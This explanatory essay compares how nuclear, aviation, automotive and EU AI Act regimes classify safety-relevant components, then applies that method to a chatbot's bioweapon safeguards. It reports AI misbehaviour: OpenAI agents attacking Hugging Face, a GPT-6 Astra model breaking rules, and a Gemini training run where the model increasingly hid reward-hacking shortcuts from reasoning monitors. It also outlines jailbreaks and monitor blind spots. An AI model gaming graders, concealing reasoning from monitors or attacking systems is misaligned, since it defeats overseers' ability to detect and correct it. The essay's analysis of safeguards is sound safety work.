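These documents set no easier integrity levels for learned components. If emergency braking needs ASIL D, it still needs ASIL D when a trained network does part of the job. The designers have to provide evidence that the network meets the requirement, or move the requirement to something they can assure, such as a second sensor with conventional software.

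### Who assigns the level, and who checks it?

The company that designs or runs the system proposes the AI component's classification level, and whoever checks the company's other safety claims also checks that level. No regime has created a new authority to classify AI components.

| Setting | Who assigns the level | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial systems using TR 5469** | Developer of the system | A functional safety assessor, if the developer also follows IEC 61508 |
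| **Nuclear plants** | Operator or designer | The nuclear regulator |
| **Aircraft** | Manufacturer | The aviation authority, or the manufacturer's employees acting for it |
| **Cars in the United States** | Manufacturer | No authority before sale, though the regulator can order a recall |
| **Cars in the EU** | Manufacturer | An approval authority, for the systems that need its approval |

Individual components get the least outside scrutiny in cars. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the most critical work, but the reviewer can belong to the same company. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards. EU approval authorities examine the safety of automated driving systems before sale, but carmakers assign integrity levels to the components inside them.

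For industrial systems, IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor as the integrity level rises, up to a separate organisation at the highest level. This works for AI inside a safety function, but AI at level D has no safety function and so no integrity level of its own. An assessor of the hydrogen shutdown system would check that the forecast cannot interfere with the valves, but might never ask how operators use the display. How closely anyone else examines the AI could then depend on the developer's own judgement that it has no effect on safety. Similarly, a manufacturer that puts a medical device in the EU's lowest class usually avoids review by a notified body.

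## Who classifies AI systems under the EU AI Act, and who can overrule them?

The EU's AI Act also relies on the developer, which it calls the "provider", to decide first whether its AI system is "high-risk". A public authority can overrule that decision later. The rules are stricter for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can classify on its own initiative.

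The developer of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, keep detailed technical documentation, show that the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database before selling it (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). A developer that decides its system is not high-risk avoids most of this work.

### The 2026 amendments

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems before they took effect. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and entered into force three days later. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

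The EU postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Of the standards for high-risk systems, only the one on quality management had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its publisher keeps up to date.

Systems already on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until the developer significantly changes their design. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant. Boeing made a similar judgement when it extended MCAS to low speeds without updating the formal safety assessment.

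### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6, in the European Commission's text, gives two routes to high-risk status. The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires a third party to assess it. These products include toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The listed-use route covers eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

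The product route borrows the third-party condition from other laws, so two equally dangerous AI systems can have a different status. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows official standards. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that some companies had hoped this choice would also take their AI out of the high-risk category, but the Commission rejected that reading. The 2026 amendments do exclude from that category products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

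High-risk AI systems are not always checked by an outsider. A manufacturer can assess its own product if the product law allows this and it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require outside assessment by a notified body. The developer of a recruitment tool therefore decides whether the tool is high-risk and, if it is, certifies that it complies.

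For cars and aircraft, the high-risk label has little direct effect, because the EU applies the requirements through the laws on those products. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

### What makes an AI system a safety component?

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function (the purpose test) or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property (the failure test). The 2026 amendments added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce those dangers. The European Commission had proposed almost the same wording two months earlier in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

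The developer has a lot of control over the purpose test because it states the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on how the system behaves. The Commission names the system's architecture and an analysis of its possible failures as the main evidence for the failure test.

| AI system | Is its purpose to reduce a safety risk? | Would its failure endanger people or property? | Safety component? |
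|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near** | Yes | No need to ask | Yes |
| **System that times lift doors for efficiency** | No | Yes, the doors could injure someone | Yes |
| **System that makes a gas appliance burn efficiently** | No | Yes, if a fault could cause a fire or carbon monoxide | Yes |
| **System that targets crop spraying** | No | Yes, if it could spray people nearby | Yes |
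| **System that forecasts crop yields** | No | No | No |
| **System that recommends music in a toy** | No | No | No |

A safety component is high-risk only if the product it is part of needs a third-party assessment. The Commission expects most AI in household appliances not to count as a safety component, because a faulty thermostat usually causes only discomfort or a higher bill. But a thermostat whose failure could endanger someone's health would be a safety component.

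The amended Article 6 excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if it serves only non-safety aspects of things like convenience, performance or quality control. Any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still meets the definition, so a developer cannot exempt such a system by describing it as a convenience feature.

The failure test considers only whether the failure would endanger anyone or anything, while the IAEA's method grades how severe the result would be.

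The law also leaves open how likely the harm must be. The Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, but the danger must be more than theoretical. Its draft guidelines sometimes refer to failures that "could" endanger people, while the amended Article 6 uses "would". A strict reading of "would" might exclude a system whose failures are usually harmless but occasionally kill someone, so the final guidelines should clarify the threshold.

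Under the draft, safety functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm and supervising another safety system. The hydrogen forecast for ships would therefore probably meet the purpose test, although its developers placed it at the level for AI with no effect on safety. If such a forecast were part of a regulated product, the AI Act could subject it to scrutiny that TR 5469 would not.

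### The guidelines are still a draft

The Commission published the guidelines on May 19, 2026, and took comments until June 23. The Act had required them by February 2. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* reports that a Commission official had said in January that they needed more work to give companies legal certainty.

The guidelines appear not to be final yet. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated November 12, still calls them a draft. On the same day, the Commission published final guidelines on the Act's duty to label AI-generated content, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a web page for developers, combines the draft's examples with the definition of a safety component from before the July amendment.

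Developers have good reason to follow the draft, since it shows how the Commission reads the law. But even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Claiming that a listed use is not high-risk

Suppose a company sells AI software that helps employers to recruit staff. Recruitment is a listed use, so the software is high-risk unless the company can claim an exemption under Article 6(3). It has to conclude that the software poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The software must also do at least one of the following:

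- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare material for an assessment.

A program that only converts applications to a common format would probably be exempt from high-risk classification. The Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk, so a program that scores candidates by their personal characteristics would not be exempt. Having a manager approve the ranking may not change the classification, because under the draft guidelines, according to Legal 500, the assessment considers how much the AI actually influences the decision.

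Under Article 6(4), a company that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the software goes on sale and give the document to an authority on request. It must also register the software in the EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the final amendments only shortened it. Companies must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the software.

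An official who consults the database therefore sees the claim without the reasons for it, much as American nuclear reviewers often see a component's class without its safety function. The official can ask for the full assessment, but has little information for deciding which registered developers to ask.

The duties to document and register also apply only when a developer accepts that its system's use is on the list of high-risk uses. If the developer decides that the use is not listed, or that the system is not a safety component, Article 6(4) does not require it to record anything. Such a system is missing from the list that an inspector would check, as Salem's shutdown breakers were.

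### General-purpose tools and agents

A chatbot that can draft a poem can also rank job applicants, so its intended purpose depends heavily on how the developer describes it. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An authority therefore has to compare all the developer's materials, including its examples and sales documents.

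If a developer has clearly excluded high-risk uses and a customer uses the tool for one anyway, the customer can legally become the provider. Data Protection Report gives the example of a company that builds an agent (an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself) to screen CVs. The company must then classify the agent and meet the requirements for high-risk systems, even if it did not train a model.

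The customer may know little about the model inside its agent. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless the developer clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires companies that supply a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. An agent's builder would be wise to settle these terms before starting work, because it cannot classify the agent reliably without knowing how the model fails.

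Developers could also claim an exemption for a combined system by describing each step separately. For example, an agent might extract dates from CVs, compare them with a job description, look up the applicants' former employers and produce a shortlist. A developer could describe the first step as a narrow procedural task and the next two as preparation. But the exemption depends on whether an AI system materially influences the decision, and the agent as a whole chooses who gets an interview. It is therefore sensible to classify the whole agent by what its steps achieve together.

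### How an authority overrules the developer

The European Commission's text of *Article 80* sets out what happens when an authority doubts an exemption for a listed use:

1. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk. It then evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the developer to meet the requirements and can set a deadline.
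3. If people also use the system in other countries, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the developer misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market.

The developer also faces a fine if the authority establishes that the developer chose the wrong class to avoid the requirements. Authorities can carry out checks and use the EU database to find such cases.

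artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which this procedure applies. The classification rules that it enforces will not apply until December 2027, so for 16 months authorities have a procedure for overruling exemptions but no exemptions to overrule.

Article 80 does not cover the product route. An authority that thinks a developer has overlooked a safety component would have to use its general market surveillance powers or the law governing the product. The Act also has no general equivalent of the procedure that settles disputes over a medical device's class before the device is sold.

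Member states choose their own authorities. In Germany the main one is the Federal Network Agency, while the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in financial services. But the 2026 amendments give the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for some systems. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

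If the maker of a large language model sells its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office supervises the assistant. If an unrelated company builds a similar assistant on the same model, a national authority supervises it. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, whoever built the model.

The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect the developer's premises and appoint outside experts. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Overseeing both the model and the system should help the Office understand how they work together. But a national authority that discovers a dangerous misclassification by one of these companies may have to wait for the Office to decide.

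### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act classifies general-purpose models separately. Under *Article 51*, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high impact capabilities"), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

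Developers can estimate this figure before training. Training a common type of language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the threshold.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The duty can therefore arise before the model is finished. *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, justifies this on the grounds that developers plan training carefully and allocate the computing power beforehand.

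When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception that presents no systemic risk. It must provide evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk if the developer has failed to notify it. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may need this designation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains.

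The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. It lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

| | **Exemption for a listed use** | **Model with systemic risk** |
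|---|---|---|
| **Basis of the classification** | The developer's judgement that the risk is not significant | High capabilities, which the law presumes above a computing threshold, or a Commission decision |
| **What the developer submits** | A database entry, and its assessment if an authority asks | A notification with supporting information |
| **If nobody objects** | The system stays outside the high-risk rules | A model above the threshold is presumed to have high impact capabilities |
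| **Who can overrule the developer** | A national authority or the AI Office | The Commission |

The main difference is that an authority has to find a reason to question an exemption, while the developer of a model above the threshold has to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

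The threshold makes this arrangement practical because an authority can check how much computing went into a model more easily than it can check a forecast of harm. But danger also depends on what the model can do and who can use it. A developer that achieves the same capabilities with less computing cannot tell from a simple figure that it must notify the Commission. The Commission can designate such a model itself, but only if someone notices the model.

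### Should an authority approve the classification first?

Like a nuclear operator, an AI developer has a financial reason to choose the lower class. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a developer that classifies its system too high faces unnecessary expense and delay, while one that classifies it too low risks fines and loss of market access. The penalties for classifying too low apply only if someone discovers the error.

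Suppose, using invented figures, that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost a developer €200,000, and that an authority that caught it avoiding them would fine it €2 million and make it comply. A developer that cared only about money would gain by claiming the exemption if the chance of being caught was below about 9 percent.

In doubtful cases the expected penalty may be much smaller, because Article 80 provides for fines only when developers miss the deadline or misclassify a system to avoid the requirements. A developer with a plausible but weak argument might therefore lose little by claiming the exemption and waiting for someone to object. It would still risk its reputation, and an authority might be able to fine it under other articles for selling a noncompliant high-risk system. The rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how often developers will misuse the exemption.

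The main argument against prior approval is that authorities could not handle the work. Some countries were late in setting up their authorities. If one authority received 2,000 exemption claims a year and spent two days on each, it would need about 18 full-time reviewers for these claims alone. Prior approval would also delay many harmless tools, and some approvals would soon be out of date because developers update software so often.

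In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that developers send their reasons for an exemption to an authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act instead requires developers to document their reasons and register the system.

The shortage of staff is a convincing argument against reviewing every claim in full, but a weak one against requiring developers to submit their reasons. An official who spent 15 minutes on a short summary of each of the 2,000 claims would need 500 hours, about a third of a working year, and could then ask for the full assessment in doubtful cases and in a random sample of the others. The EU removed the summary from the database, which spared each developer from writing a few sentences but made this check much harder.

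Authorities could require prior approval only for the few exemptions where an error could kill people, such as those for AI in critical infrastructure. They would also have to search the market for systems that their developers never thought were on the list.

### The Act classifies whole systems

The test under the AI Act is whether an AI system is a "safety component" of the product around it. If the system is high-risk, the requirements apply to the whole system. The technical documentation must describe how the system's software components fit together, but the developer does not have to rank them by how much safety depends on each.

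A lift might have an AI system that uses a camera and a trained model to decide when to close the doors. If a separate mechanical switch reverses the doors whenever they touch someone, much of the passengers' safety depends on that switch. Without the switch, it depends on the camera and the model. The AI system could be classified as high-risk in either case, so an inspector could not tell from that label which part to examine first.

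The systemic-risk label applies to a whole general-purpose model, though some of the protection against harm may come from filters and monitoring outside the model. The Act does not grade these safeguards, but developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help them comply with the Act.

One of the 2026 amendments comes closer to identifying an AI system's safety-relevant components. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not meant for this but could foreseeably and reproducibly do it, the developer may sell it only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Permission to sell such a system can therefore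 depend on a filter or on refusal training, but the amendment does not require the developer to record how much it relies on each safeguard.

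## Which parts of a general-purpose AI system would be on the list?

A developer could record how much it relies on each safeguard by using the nuclear industry's method of identifying safety functions before components. Suppose the product is a chatbot built on a general-purpose model that the developer runs on its own computers, and anyone can open an account. The model could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and the developer must prevent users from getting that help.

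### From possible events to safety functions

Nuclear designers begin with a list of events that could start an accident. For the chatbot, the list might include these:

- a person with little training asks directly for instructions;
- a more skilful user disguises the request, a trick known as a jailbreak;
- a user divides the project into many questions that each look harmless;
- a customer retrains the model through the developer's own service until it stops refusing;
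- a thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere;
- a software update accidentally disconnects a safeguard.

AI developers call this step threat modelling. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum (an association of large AI companies), treats it as the basis for choosing and testing safeguards. Threat modelling naturally focuses on attackers, so a developer could easily overlook the last event on the list, which needs no attacker.

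The developer then describes what the system has to achieve, without naming a device: "withhold dangerous help", for example, rather than "filter the output". The chatbot needs at least five functions:

1. limit the dangerous knowledge that the system can supply;
2. withhold dangerous help when someone asks for it;
3. recognise people who keep trying, and stop them;
4. keep the model in a place where these protections apply;
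5. find out when a protection is weak or has failed, and make the service safe again.

How strictly to treat these functions depends on what could happen if they failed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets AI laws, has three tiers of biological and chemical capability. At the second, a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and a biological weapon could kill far more. The function of withholding dangerous help would therefore belong in the highest category of any of the nuclear schemes.

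### The candidate components

| Component | Main function | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data, and the filter that cleans them** | Limit dangerous knowledge | The model works out a dangerous method from harmless facts |
| **Model weights** (the numbers set by training) | Withhold dangerous help | A new version refuses less often than the old one |
| **Refusal training** | Withhold dangerous help | The model answers a disguised request |
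| **Input and output filters** | Withhold dangerous help | The filter does not recognise a harmful answer |
| **Account checks** | Stop people who keep trying | A banned user opens another account |
| **Usage monitoring** | Stop people who keep trying | An alert waits all weekend for a reviewer |
| **Weight security** | Keep the model where protections apply | An intruder copies the weights |
| **Tests** | Find weak protections | A test underestimates what the model can do |
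| **Procedure for withdrawing a model** | Make the service safe again | Nobody on duty has the authority to use it |
| **Training settings** | Support several of the others | A penalty teaches the model to hide what a monitor looks for |

Most of these components appear in some form in the Frontier Model Forum's report, which sorts safeguards into five families: limiting capabilities, shaping behaviour, detecting misuse, controlling access and supporting outside defenders. The report deliberately leaves out company security and governance, so a developer that copied its headings could overlook the security of model weights or the question of who has the authority to withdraw a model.

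The list also needs to include the parts that each entry depends on, just as a pump depends on its motor and power supply. A filter depends on the software that sends every answer through it and on the threshold at which it blocks an answer. Someone also has to decide what the chatbot does when the filter stops working. If the chatbot keeps answering, even a brief outage leaves its answers unfiltered, however accurate the filter normally is.

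Capability tests belong on the list even though they do not block anything. Developers usually test a model's capabilities first and add the stricter safeguards only if the model crosses a threshold. If a test wrongly puts a model below the threshold, the developer may never add several other components on the list. OpenAI partly allows for this kind of error by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

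Tests of the safeguards matter too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an automated system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In October 2026 it reported that it had met this goal, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September. If Anthropic now relies on that system to find weaknesses, a fault in it could leave a weakness in the filters undetected.

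### Speed, and harm that nobody can undo

The IAEA's method ranks a function partly by how soon the plant needs it. A chatbot's filter has to act before the user sees the answer, but monitoring is slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI designed it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. A monitor of chatbot users with the same delay could not stop the first harmful answer, and nobody can take back instructions that a user has already saved. Monitoring and withdrawal mainly limit further harm, so they would probably rank below the filter.

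Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief can run the model without the filter, the account checks or the monitoring, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that safeguards on a released model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Weight security therefore has no back-up, like the shell of a reactor's pressure vessel.

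A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up the same protections. Only the safeguards added during training remain, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training. The filter that cleans the training data would then be one of the few remaining ways to limit dangerous help, so it might reasonably be in the top class for a model with public weights but in a middle class for a hosted chatbot.

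Data filtering has limits. The same knowledge of pathogens can help with a vaccine or a weapon, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful to scientists. A user can also paste the missing knowledge into the conversation.

### How important is the filter?

The numbers in this example are invented. People send the chatbot 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. The model refuses 90 percent of them and answers the other 100. A filter checks those answers and misses 5 percent, so five harmful answers reach users. Without the filter, all 100 would reach them. The ratio of 100 to 5, which is 20, plays the same role as risk achievement worth in a reactor's risk model.

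This calculation assumes that the filter works as well on the answers that get past the model as on any others. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the filter. If the filter misses half of the 100 answers, 50 reach users and the ratio falls to 2. Under a rule based on this ratio, the filter's class depends on whether the two safeguards fail in the same cases.

Testing the safeguards separately may not show which case applies. Suppose the developer tests the filter alone, on harmful answers to all 1,000 requests, and it misses 50. If those 50 are spread evenly, five are among the 100 requests that the model would answer. If the same disguises fool both safeguards, all 50 could be among those 100.

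| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests the model answers, tested alone** | 100 | 100 |
| **Harmful answers the filter misses, tested alone** | 50 | 50 |
| **Harmful answers that reach users** | 5 | 50 |
| **If the filter fails completely** | 100 (ratio 20) | 100 (ratio 2) |
| **If refusal training fails completely** | 50 (ratio 10) | 50 (ratio 1) |

In the second case, the filter would have caught every answer that the model refuses to give. Refusal training therefore adds no protection, even though both safeguards would have good test results.

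The ratio can also mislead, as it can when engineers compare two reactors. The filter would easily pass the American nuclear threshold of 2 in the first case and just miss it in the second, although the second chatbot gives out ten times as many harmful answers. The developer can avoid this by also counting the extra harmful answers that would reach users without the filter. There would be 95 in the first case and 50 in the second, and either number is a good reason to put the filter in the top class.

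Under the British scheme, the filter could be in Class 1, as the principal means of withholding dangerous help, and refusal training in Class 2. But a filter that misses one harmful answer in 20 is only as reliable as a Class 3 component, and the two safeguards together would reach only Class 2 reliability, even if they failed independently. The comparison is rough, because ONR's figures were not meant for attackers who search for weaknesses, but it illustrates that a component can be vital to safety and much less reliable than its importance requires.

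### Do safeguards fail together?

If a developer builds the filter from a model closely related to the one it supervises, the two may fail on the same cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has warned that models of the same family may share blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a security simulation, the institute used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to review records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. The reviewing model missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the earlier model's full written reasoning.

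The result is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence of shared blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, so the test cannot show whether an unrelated model would have done better. The published account also doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop. But the experiment suggests that what a monitor reads can matter as much as which model it uses, so a monitor's entry on the list should specify both.

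A direct way to measure the overlap is to attack the complete system. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers test safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests help them find and fix a particular weakness, while combined tests can expose problems that arise even when each component works correctly on its own. In the example, only the combined test would show whether there were five harmful answers or 50.

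Attackers can also try more than once. When the failures are independent, each request has a 0.5 percent chance of success. Someone who sends 200 different requests has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if every attempt has the same odds. If monitoring closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But a person who can open 20 accounts can still make 200 attempts, so the value of monitoring depends on the account checks. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably have a higher chance of success than these estimates.

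### Why training settings belong on the list

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. A setting chosen during training can make such a monitor less useful even if no one changes the monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for earning credit without really doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

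Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

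A monitor that relied on the model's mentions of its shortcuts could therefore have detected at most 89 percent of them at the start and 64 percent at the end. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to how many there were, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the most likely cause. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a product.

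The penalty fits the IAEA's rule for components that could impair a safety function without serving one, because it was meant to improve the model's work but also made a monitor ineffective. Its entry on the list would include which text each reward or penalty is computed from, who may change this, and how the developer checks afterwards for shortcuts the model takes without mentioning them.

Google already has a rule for part of this. In a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their results as a training signal. A controlled entry would make someone responsible for checking a run against that rule before it starts. This check matters because the penalty reached the reasoning by accident.

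The incident concerned shortcuts, and nobody has shown that the same mistake would hide a model's reasoning about weapons. But thezvi lists monitors of the model's reasoning among the safeguards Google uses when Gemini answers users. If the hosted chatbot had such a monitor, its developer would have good reason to classify the training settings that affect the monitor as safety-relevant.

### What developers already identify

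Developers already name most of these components in their published safety policies. METR compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025. All 12 included safeguards for released models, 11 included weight security, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

Of the approaches compared, OpenAI's is the closest to classification by function. The company identifies the ways a particular release could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, and sets a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. It does not sort the safeguards into classes, which would require ranking them by how much harm would follow if each one failed.

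Anthropic's policy, in the version METR examined, called for a series of defensive layers, each meant to catch what the earlier ones missed. It also required the company to explain how a model would meet the standard on a partner's computers, where the safeguards might differ. Amazon's policy included security measures to protect the safeguards, as well as the weights, from tampering.

xAI set a numerical limit for the whole system, which had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the invented example, the chatbot with independent safeguards would easily meet this limit, and the one with overlapping safeguards would just fail it. A limit like this is useful for deciding whether to release a system. But a developer could meet it with one good filter or with three mediocre safeguards, and the number would not tell a maintenance engineer which component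 to protect.

How much a developer relies on a component can also change during a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI relies more on monitoring and isolated computing environments during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI is judging how important these components are, although it does not assign them classes. An equipment list for AI would need to give each component a separate class for each stage, much as nuclear designers analyse each plant state separately.

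OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. Its public framework describes this practice but doesn't give the justification for any particular model. Boeing's classification of MCAS lacked this kind of record when the function changed.

Outsiders can learn less about the components than about the policies. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, yet thezvi found its description of the safeguards vague and attributed this to trade secrets. A detailed list of filters and their weaknesses would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it confidential, but a developer could still make one.

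### Who chooses the safeguards?

The developer classifies the safety-relevant components of an AI system. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, leaves the developer in the same position. Its chapter on safety and security is for models with systemic risk. In extracts that METR reproduces, the code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

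- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

For each risk, signatories define tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories also commit to protecting their models from theft and unauthorised access.

The tiers classify the model by its hazard, but the code has no matching scale for the components that control it. The code gives examples of suitable safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse, but the developer decides which to use. Signatories must describe to the AI Office their safeguards and the limitations of those safeguards. A developer could comply without stating whether the filter or the refusal training matters more.

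Letting developers choose their own safeguards is sensible while the technology changes so quickly, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. But the code could still require them to rank the safeguards they choose, which is how British nuclear operators already work.

### Can anyone classify behaviour that is spread through the weights?

Nobody can point to the part that makes a language model refuse to help with weapons, as a nuclear engineer can point to a valve. The refusal depends on a great many weights that also have other functions, including storing the dangerous knowledge itself. A critic could reasonably say that a list of components makes no sense for a language model.

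One option is to classify the weights as a single item, identified by version. Designers do the same with the shell of a pressure vessel, whose strength depends on the whole wall. The drawback is that any retraining, even to improve the model's poetry, creates a new version, and someone has to confirm its class and test results. That requirement is probably right for a component in the highest safety class.

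The developer can also classify the process that produced the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties the researchers studied in Gemini seem to come from pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples of good answers. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, seem to matter less. If that is right, Google could give the fine-tuning examples a higher class than many other training materials, even though nobody can find their effect in particular weights.

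The result surprised the researchers, who caution against applying it to other companies' models and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. Each developer would therefore need its own evidence about which stages matter, and new evidence when it changed its training methods.

Neither reply separates the knowledge from the refusals. Nuclear designers prefer to keep a hazard and its protection apart, so that one fault cannot affect both. A chatbot has that separation only if some of its protection is outside the model. This is a strong argument for giving the filter a higher class than the refusal training, as long as the filter does not share the model's weaknesses.

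### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more fundamentally to safety methods that focus on component failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems result from interactions between components that all work as designed.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, which the software registered as contact with the ground, and it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors behaved normally and the software followed its requirements, so an engineer who asked what would happen if each part broke could have missed the problem.

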